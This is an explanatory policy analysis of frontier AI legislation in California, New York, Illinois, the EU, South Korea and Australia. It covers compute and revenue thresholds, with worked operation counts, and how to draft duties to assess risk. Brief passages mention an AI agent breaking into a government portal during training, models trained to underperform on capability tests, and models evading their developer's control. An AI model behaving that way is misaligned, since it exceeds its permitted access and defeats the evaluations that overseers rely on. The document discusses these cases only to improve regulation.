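California enacted its statute after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, and their report proposed the "trust but verify" approach that Singer and colleagues now defend. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed the report. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of the statutes of 2025, filed on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's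 *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. Besides safety frameworks, it covers transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster.

The central duty in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is for a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" a list of subjects. The company decides what to write about each subject the state lists. The law includes a finding that the aim is "to create more transparency" and that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care, which the law does not define.

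A developer that ignores its own policy now breaks the law, and the state can take it to court, whereas in 2024 it risked embarrassment. The developer can still rewrite the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. It can also black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator at least knows that the original exists.

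A law that punishes companies only for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of "at least 200 hours of expert testing". Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the questions California has to settle as it implements SB 53, and they write that the law should not be the final chapter.

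New York started from a different text but ended up with a law close to California's. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, a common practice in New York. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's but kept several important provisions of the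 original.

Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department may be able to act without waiting for the legislature if frameworks turn out to be vague. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. Singer and colleagues count both it and New York's law among those that SB 53 inspired.

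### The EU's act and its code

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

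The Act states each duty in a few lines. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the code in a process run by the Commission's AI Office, with comments from around a thousand participants, including the companies. They published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the date set in the Act and about three weeks before the duties began, so developers that had waited for it had little time to adapt.

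Signing the code is optional, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both remain subject to the Act, so a company that refuses the code has the same duties but loses the convenience of a known way to meet them. The Commission can also make an approved code generally valid across the EU, or write common rules itself if a code proves inadequate. Companies that help draft a code therefore know that stalling may lead to rules they like less.

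This route allows the duty to assess systemic risk to stay in the Act for a decade while successive codes replace one another. But changing the code takes another round of drafting and consultation, and the first round took most of a year. In a dispute with a company outside the code, the regulator and the company still argue over what a short sentence in the Act requires, as they would if there were no code.

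### Government frameworks and technical standards in China and the UK

China has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework each year since 2024. The national standards committee for cybersecurity produced the first edition. The 2025 edition pairs a catalogue of risks with technical and organisational countermeasures, and version 3.0 adds a part on agents. A framework like this carries no penalty of its own, but Chinese regulators can give such documents force indirectly by asking companies to follow them in a procedure they must pass. For example, the 2023 measures on generative AI require some services offered to the public to undergo a security assessment, and the same committee wrote the technical document that explains how to do one. That document later became a recommended national standard.

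The UK also began with encouragement, asking frontier developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its AI summit in November 2023 (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). In September 2026 the Prime Minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains the institute's part in this work and argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks appear during development. The institute plans to work out better practices with developers, which could later feed into formal technical standards, but says it does not want to "mandate requirements".

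An institute with three years of testing experience is well placed to write such material. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues the same for these institutes in general, because they combine technical staff with the standing of a government body. They have also started to write together. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of ten members, including Australia, completed its first guidance on testing AI in July.

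The institute depends on the companies it would be guiding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but note that it has no legal power to make companies share models and that its access has been under threat. This dependence gives it a reason to write practices that developers will find comfortable.

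In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assess 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026 and find a similar imbalance. Most are relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability.

A standard can have very different force depending on how it is applied. The research organisation RAND describes four possible arrangements for AI security. A government could enforce standards against high-risk developers, or make authorisation a condition of selling to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify firms that comply, or companies could regulate themselves while the government contributes intelligence and technical help. The same security requirements could be used in all four, so a government that has only the requirements has not yet chosen how much force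 to give them.

### South Korea's act and decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry. Its rules for companies cover transparency to users, "high-impact" uses such as health care, and the safety of systems trained with very large amounts of computation. Operators of those large systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and maintain a way to respond to accidents.

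Under the Act, a presidential decree sets the amount of computation that triggers the safety duty, and ministry notices specify how to carry it out. The government also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, so as of December 2026 the duty exists in law but the government has had little opportunity to penalize violations.

A government can amend a decree in months without reopening the Act, which is useful for thresholds that go out of date quickly. But important decisions made by decree also receive less scrutiny. If the decree sets the threshold above every model in service, the Act's safety duty will be in force but apply to no one. Legislators can guard against this by stating in the Act what the decree must achieve, for instance that it must cover any model as capable as the leading models.

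### How a law refers to a standard or a code

Three of these routes depend on one document pointing to another, and the wording of the pointer decides how much the second document matters.

The strongest wording is a command, such as "the developer must comply with standard X". Any departure from the standard is then a breach of the law. SB 53 uses one of the weakest forms. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards", according to a digest on the legislative site Plural Policy. A developer could meet this requirement by explaining that it considered the standards and found most of them unsuitable.

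A presumption of conformity is in between. A developer that follows the named standard counts as having met the legal duty unless the regulator shows otherwise. If a regulator accuses a developer of assessing cyber risk badly and there is no presumption, the developer has to persuade the regulator that its own method was good enough. With a presumption, the developer produces records showing that it followed the standard, and the regulator has to find a gap in the records or in the standard. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If the standard covers tests of a model's hacking ability but not theft of its weights, the developer still has to persuade the regulator that its security is good enough.

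Under the EU's Act, a developer gets this presumption by following a harmonised standard. A European standards body writes the standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission then publishes a reference to it. If the standards bodies do not deliver a suitable standard, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption. The code of practice is a stopgap until a harmonised standard covers the duty. A developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Act does not attach the same presumption to it, a distinction that lawyers and journalists often miss.

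The most common pitfall is a reference that becomes outdated. A law can name one edition of a standard, or it can name the standard "as amended from time to time". If it names one edition, later revisions don't apply. This is a serious problem for AI because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the existing risk management standards predate general-purpose models. A law passed in 2022 that named the best edition then available would have required nothing about agents that break into websites.

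Naming the standard "as amended" fixes that but runs into limits on delegation, because whoever edits the standard, possibly an unelected private committee, also changes the law. US federal regulations may therefore incorporate only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved. Constitutions also limit what a legislature can delegate to its own government. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a subject to the legislature, and South Korea's constitution allows decrees on delegated matters only within a scope that the delegating Act specifically defines. A clause that lets a regulator "specify tests of whether a model can help someone disable essential services" is much easier to defend against a legal challenge than one that lets it "make rules for safe AI".

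Who sits on the committee also matters. Developers know the most about their models and have the staff to attend every meeting, so consulting them can end with their own practice becoming the official text. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every company policy METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, which the EU code and SB 53 have since adopted. Thresholds may well be the right method, but the companies read one another's policies, so their agreement is weak evidence that the method works.

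*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that any federal law must, at a minimum, not leave developers to set the standards alone. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator set them, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. Standards could never fall below a level already set, and the plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

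The rule against lowering standards would stop competition from gradually weakening them, but it could also force the regulator to keep a bad test. If researchers found that a required hacking benchmark measured nothing useful, a company could argue for dropping it and a critic could reply that the law forbids any reduction. The rule works only if "level" refers to the protection the public gets, not to each individual requirement.

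### One duty drafted three ways

A legislator who has picked a route still has to choose between a principle and a detailed rule. A principle states the required result and leaves the method to the developer. It covers dangers nobody foresaw, but the developer cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy it. A detailed rule is easier to follow and check, but it goes out of date faster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of how developers test for dangerous abilities, describes itself as a snapshot of current practice because the science is moving so quickly. Copying it into a statute would fix those practices in law. A legislator can avoid choosing between a principle and a detailed rule by requiring developers to disclose their own methods.

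Take the duty to assess cyber risk before releasing a model. The wording and the numbers below are invented. As a principle it might read:

> A developer must not release a frontier model until it has taken reasonable steps to find out whether the model could substantially help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

As a detailed rule:

> In the 60 days before release, the developer must run every task in Schedule 2 at least 20 times on the version it will release, with all misuse filters switched off. It must send the full results to the regulator 14 days before release.

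As a disclosure duty:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must publish its method for assessing whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, with a summary of the results. The developer must follow the published method.

The differences show up when a developer behaves badly, or behaves well and misses something.

| What the developer did | Principle | Detailed rule | Disclosure duty |
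|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no tests at all | Breach | Breach | Breach, unless its published method involves no tests |
| Gave the model a multiple-choice quiz on hacking, and said so | Arguable | Breach | No breach |
| Published a demanding method, then skipped half of it | Breach only if the remaining half was not reasonable | Breach only if it skipped tasks in Schedule 2 | Breach |
| Ran every task in Schedule 2, though its engineers knew that ten copies working together could break in where one could not | Probably a breach | No breach | No breach, unless its method covered groups of copies |

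The regulator also needs different evidence for each instrument. Under the detailed rule, a fairly junior inspector can compare test logs with a schedule. Under the disclosure duty, the inspector compares the published method with the company's internal records, and so needs a legal right to see them. The principle is the most expensive to enforce. To win the quiz case, the regulator would have to bring experts to testify that competent developers let the model attempt real break-ins, and the company would bring its own experts to disagree.

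The last row is the best argument for having a principle anyway, because the developer knew about the danger and only the principle reliably covers that case. But a court judging after a disaster will find it easy to call any missing test unreasonable, and developers can fairly complain if they could not have known beforehand what the law required. Hochul raised this kind of objection to the first version of the RAISE Act.

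A code of practice can address most of that complaint. The statute states the principle and requires the developer to publish its method. The code lists tests that will normally be enough, and the regulator updates the list. A developer that follows the code gets a presumption in its favour, which it loses if it knew of a danger the code did not cover. That exception would have to be in the statute, since an ordinary presumption might protect the developer in the last row of the table. A government without the staff to maintain a code could start with the principle and the disclosure duty, and expect to rely mostly on disclosure for the first few years.

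Australia's announcement contains a principle (manage serious risks) and a disclosure duty (publish a framework). Its sixth duty is to update practices as standards evolve, which means following standards that change after Parliament has voted. Under the Legislation Act 2003, regulations cannot incorporate later changes to an outside document unless the parent Act shows a contrary intention. If the government wants its regulations to follow the standards automatically, the bill will have to permit this.

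## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Australia's six duties will apply to frontier AI companies, but the government has not yet decided which companies those are. Its bill will need a coverage threshold. A threshold that is too high would leave dangerous models outside every duty in the bill, while one that is too low would require start-ups to write safety reports about models that could not hurt anyone.

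### What a threshold can measure

Nobody can tell how dangerous a model is from its design, so legislators use something easier to observe.

| Test | What it stands in for | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | General ability, which tends to rise with the amount of training | Train more efficiently, copy a larger model's outputs, or let a smaller model think for longer in use |
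| Revenue | The means to comply, and roughly how many people the developer reaches | Live on investors' money with nothing on sale |
| Research spending | The means to build the next frontier model | Move costs to a partner company or book them under another heading |
| Measured capability | The danger itself | Test weakly, or train the model to do badly on the test |
| Designation by a regulator | An official's judgement of all the evidence | Withhold information, or challenge the decision in court |

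The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out criteria for the state's technology department to use when it advises on new definitions. Developers should be able to apply a definition before training starts, it should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Training compute meets the first two criteria well. A developer plans a large training run around its computing budget, so it knows the figure months ahead, but outsiders have to estimate it.

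Revenue is easier to verify because accountants audit it, but it measures commercial success, so a revenue threshold would miss a laboratory with billions from investors and no product. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory, though companies decide how to label much of what they spend.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about, but developers learn the result only after training. A law that uses it also needs another threshold to determine who must run the tests. Capability therefore works better as a second stage that determines what companies already covered by the law must do. The US executive order of June 2026 combines capability with designation, but its classified test covers only hacking, not biological weapons.

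Developers have recently discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a law that set its threshold by loss would not account for any dangerous skills the model gained in that stage.

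### Counting the operations

Compute is the test that most laws use, and anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can estimate it:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it afterwards takes about four more operations. Only active parameters count because many models use just a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the idle ones need no arithmetic.

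A model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The formula covers only the first stage of training. SB 53 also counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, and New York and Illinois copied the clause. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning before release and another 4 × 10^25 operations of training the next year. The total rises from 3.6 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 and then to 10.6 × 10^25, which is over the 10^26 threshold although no single run came near it. A developer that updates one model for years can exceed the threshold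 without planning to, so it needs to keep a running total.

The statutes also count every operation equally, whether the chip calculates with 8-bit numbers or more precise 16-bit ones. Two developers using different precisions could therefore spend the same money on the same chips and report quite different totals.

### Where the lines are

The table gives each law's threshold and applies it to the two models, counting only their first stage of training.

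| Law | Which models | Which developers have the heavier duties | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25; the Commission can designate others | All providers of such models | In | In |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Out | In |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Out | In |
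| Illinois, SB 315 (safety frameworks from 1 January 2028) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Out | In |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26, with further conditions on how advanced the technology is and how widely it could do harm | All operators of such systems | Out | In, if it meets the other conditions |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of the one used in the three US states, and it creates a presumption of systemic risk that a provider can contest. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, the size of the training data and reach, such as 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In the three US states, the threshold is part of the legal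 definition, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not covered however dangerous it proves, and no official can designate it.

The states add the revenue test to spare smaller companies. The test counts revenue from the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a corporate group cannot avoid it by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. A developer with revenue below $500 million does not need a safety framework, but it must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clauses of SB 53 and of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* name only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under either Act for breaching these duties.

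In the original 2025 version of New York's law, described in A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model needed both 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million to count as a frontier model. The first print of the bill from the New York State Senate calculated the cost from average cloud prices, so a developer with its own cheap chips could not claim a lower figure. A fixed dollar threshold still exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. At a hypothetical price of $1.40 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 costs $140 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $70 million and the law no longer covers the model.

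The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act also defined a large developer by its total spending on compute. In 2026 the legislature replaced that measure with revenue, a change that narrowed the group with the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The current Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI.

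### Frontier models below the line

The three states chose a threshold of 10^26 operations to capture the most advanced models. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the same and added that many of the models took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, reports that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the clause on later training does not bring these models over the threshold.

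Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. Kaplan said that "most" of its models, not all, fall below the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceed it. One model above the threshold is enough, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. But nearly every duty in the Act applies only to a developer's frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and could leave that model out of its safety framework and the summaries of internal-use risk that it sends to the state. California and Illinois only encourage Anthropic to report a critical safety incident involving that model.

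SB 53's whistleblower protection covers more models because it applies to foundation models, which are general-purpose models of any size. A frontier developer's employee who works on the risk of safety incidents is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from a smaller model. If the company had never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would not be a frontier developer, and the employee would not have this protection.

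Kaplan's disclosure means that publishing safety assessments for these models is voluntary again. It does not mean that the public knows less, because Anthropic publishes assessments for many models anyway. The law also gives companies a small reason to keep publication voluntary. California can fine a large developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", so a company that extends its framework to smaller models may expose itself to fines it could have avoided.

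More efficient training will keep widening this gap. Nesov guesses that the first Fable 5 model took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then need only a third as much computing for the same result. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match that model with about 10^26 operations, which is the statutory threshold. But such guesses can be badly wrong. Nesov had also estimated about 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, and revised that figure sharply after the disclosure. If a well-informed outsider can miss by that much, a regulator cannot check coverage without seeing the developer's training records.

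Lowering the compute threshold is the obvious response, but it could bring in many smaller companies. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal bill, which sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks's objection that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks has a point that the threshold would reach more companies over time, since 10^25 operations get cheaper every year. At the invented price above they cost $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. But his objection applies to a compute threshold used alone. California's legislators knew that their own threshold would miss some models, and wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies'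 models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another law.

### Attaching the rules to the company

A law can avoid some of this by first identifying the companies that could build the most dangerous models, then regulating what those companies do. SB 53 does this only in part. It uses revenue to help identify the companies, but most of its duties apply only to models above its training-compute threshold. A fully company-based law would also cover a developer's smaller models, research agents and security.

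A California bill introduced in early December 2026, SB 27, takes this approach further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The bill would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model above 10^25. One proposed rule would limit the share of such a company's computing that may go to frontier research. That rule could not work model by model, because research computing is spread over many experiments and agents that never become a product.

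The case for company-based rules is strongest for duties that concern the whole organisation, such as board oversight and security, since a thief who gets into the company's network can take any model stored there. A spending test also answers Sacks fairly well, because a start-up that trains one model for $14 million is far below $1 billion. And a developer gains nothing by splitting one large model into several specialised ones that work together, each with a modest count.

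A threshold based on company spending can miss dangerous models. A company that spends $50 million copying a leading model's abilities could have a model nearly as dangerous and still be outside the law. Companies can also structure their spending to stay under the threshold. If a laboratory and a cloud company run research through a joint venture that neither controls, a regulator may struggle to add up the total. For companies above the threshold, a duty to test everything would be too broad, since a giant firm would have to write a risk assessment even for its speech-recognition software.

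A legislator can set different thresholds for different duties. Requirements on security, governance and staff protection can apply to any company with large research spending. The legislator can also require such a company to test each model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and any smaller model that performs about as well as the company's best. These rules would miss small companies with unusually capable models. Probably the only practical way to cover them is to let a regulator designate such models individually, as the European Commission can, and that works only if the regulator notices them.

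### Models that another firm has modified

Suppose a company downloads the 1.2 × 10^26 model and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 includes the original run in the count, so the result is a frontier model with a total of 1.4 × 10^26 operations. But the company is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the computing power that "the person has used", and this company used only 2 × 10^25 operations. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* has the same wording.

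The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves those words out. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the computing power used in the original training run. Illinois could therefore argue that the fine-tuner is covered. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as excluding companies that only host, license or build applications on other developers' models. That is surely right, but it does not settle whether the law covers a company that changes the model itself.

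Coverage also depends on who fine-tunes the model. A company that has already trained a large model of its own is a frontier developer. If it fine-tunes someone else's frontier model and deploys the result, it apparently must publish a transparency report, while a start-up that does the same has no obligations.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a proportion instead. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 4 × 10^25. This rule is clear, but it misses the most worrying changes because they take little compute. Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that amount. A drafter who wants to cover this kind of change should name it in the text, for instance by giving duties to any company that removes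 a frontier model's safeguards and then distributes the result.

### Models trained on another model's outputs

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with much less computing. For example, a student model with 100 billion active parameters might train on 10 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion generated by the 1-trillion-parameter model above. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations. The EU Act's recitals also count the computing used to generate synthetic data, which adds 2 × 10^24 operations at about two per parameter per token. The total is 8 × 10^24, just below even the EU's threshold.

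New York's 2025 text would have covered this student model. It included models distilled from a frontier model if their own computing cost more than $5 million, and this one cost $8.4 million at $1.40 per 10^18 operations. An early print of the bill from the New York State Senate defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that gives a smaller model similar abilities. That definition might have left a loophole, since a developer could have the larger model grade the student's work during reinforcement learning instead of supplying answers to copy. The 2026 amendments repealed the whole provision, and neither California nor Illinois has one. The repeal is a loss because compute thresholds miss distilled models.

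### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and change the model, and the developer cannot take it back. SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. It treats a model as deployed once the developer lets outsiders use, change or copy it, which includes publishing the weights. The EU Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

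Revenue is a poor test for coverage because a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it and so stay below $500 million, even if millions of people use the model and some have removed its safeguards. Foreign models can be covered, at least on paper. New York's Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which appears to include a foreign model running on a server in Manhattan.

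Open weights help independent researchers and small firms, as supporters of an exemption for open-weight models argue. This is a reason to exempt those who download a model from the duties of those who trained it, but a weaker reason to exempt the original developer, who can test the model before publication and cannot recall the weights afterwards.

### Models that never leave the company

Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A law that covers models only once they are released would not apply to any of the three.

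The EU Act mostly has this gap. It excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and its recitals leave out a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. California, New York and Illinois do better. They define deployment as giving a third party access, so an internal model needs no transparency report. But a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments to the state, normally every three months. The states' requirements still depend on compute. If the November model took fewer than 10^26 operations, which Kaplan's general remark does not rule out, Anthropic would have no duties to the states for it until release, and very few afterwards.

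The first print of New York's 2025 bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of its model, except for training, development or evaluation. That definition might well have missed the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal during training. If Australia wants its duties to cover such an agent, its bill should apply them from the start of training, whether or not the developer has "deployed" the model.

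## Writing the duty to assess risk

A developer could satisfy the wording of Australia's planned duty to "identify and manage serious risks" by holding one meeting and recording that nobody present had concerns. To require more, a bill has to specify which harms the developer must look for, how it must work out what could lead to each one, what evidence it needs, how much risk is too much, and when it must do or repeat the work. The UK has not settled these points either. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps to fill, starting with the definition of harms and acceptable risks.

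The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out the duty to assess risk in the most detail so far. The code is voluntary, but drafters elsewhere can read the chapter as a draft of the whole duty. California's SB 53 addresses many of the same points in a few lines and leaves most of the details to developers.

### Which harms count

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly. It is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act gives no number of deaths and no sum of money. The code makes this more manageable by naming four risks that every signatory must assess:

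- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their own model might create.

SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or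 theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

The two definitions give different answers in some fairly ordinary cases.

| The risk | Catastrophic risk in California? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur follows a model's expert instructions and releases a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |
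| An unsupervised agent wrecks a port's control systems, causing $1.5 billion in damage | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal carries out the same attack with the model's help, directing and checking each step | Probably not | Yes |
| Unsupervised agents carry out ten separate attacks that cost $300 million each | No, unless they count as one incident | Yes |
| A model runs a persuasion campaign that changes the result of a national election | No | Yes |

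The third row is surprising because California's definition may leave out the most familiar kind of AI-assisted cyberattack. Criminals who use AI to hack mostly direct it themselves, at least for now. A legislator who copies the definition should probably remove the oversight condition for cyberattacks.

Other laws may still adopt California's figures. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the company's draft federal law would also apply at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Figures like these make a duty predictable, which developers reasonably want. But they define only how severe the harm must be. A developer cannot tell from them whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of that harm is "material", or whether it may release a model that carries such a chance.

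### Scenarios and evidence

The code divides the work into four steps. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable, and, if it isn't, adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

Identification ends with scenarios, which are written accounts of how the model could lead to the harm. The developer chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them, but both must be appropriate to the risk. In one possible scenario for the imaginary hacking model, a ransomware group of five people rents the model with a stolen credit card. The group can already trick a hospital employee into opening an infected file, but it doesn't know how to get from that employee's laptop to the servers that hold patient records. The model does that part, and the hospital loses its records for two weeks.

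With a scenario this specific, the developer knows what to test. A mock hospital network would reveal much more about the model's part in the attack than a multiple-choice quiz on security terms. A regulator can also dispute the scenario, objecting that real hospitals separate their networks better than the mock one does, or that the developer has forgotten about attackers who steal the model instead of renting it.

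Nobody can show that the list of scenarios is complete. Safety standards for ordinary products start with the intended use, which lets a manufacturer work through the foreseeable ways of misusing, say, an infusion pump, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues place this difficulty in the planning stage, before the developer has tested anything. They also warn against being reassured by a short list of known problems in an area, since it may only mean that researchers understand the area too poorly to identify them.

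For the analysis, the code requires evidence from sources other than the model, such as incident records, forecasts and interviews with experts. The developer must then evaluate the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, which can include question sets, red-teaming and trials that compare people working with and without the model. Testers must bring out the model's full ability. The developer uses all this evidence to build a risk model, which links the steps of each scenario, and to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a number, a score or a description in words. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and uses the findings in the next assessment.

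SB 53 requires none of these methods. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Its transparency report for a new model must summarise those assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

### Capability tiers and the acceptance criterion

People often confuse capability tiers, which describe what a model can do, with acceptance criteria, which state how much risk is tolerable. Company frameworks tend to combine the two in one sentence, such as "if the model can break into a well-defended network without human help, we will apply security level 3". That sentence includes a tier and a response, but it doesn't explain why the risk remaining after security level 3 would be acceptable.

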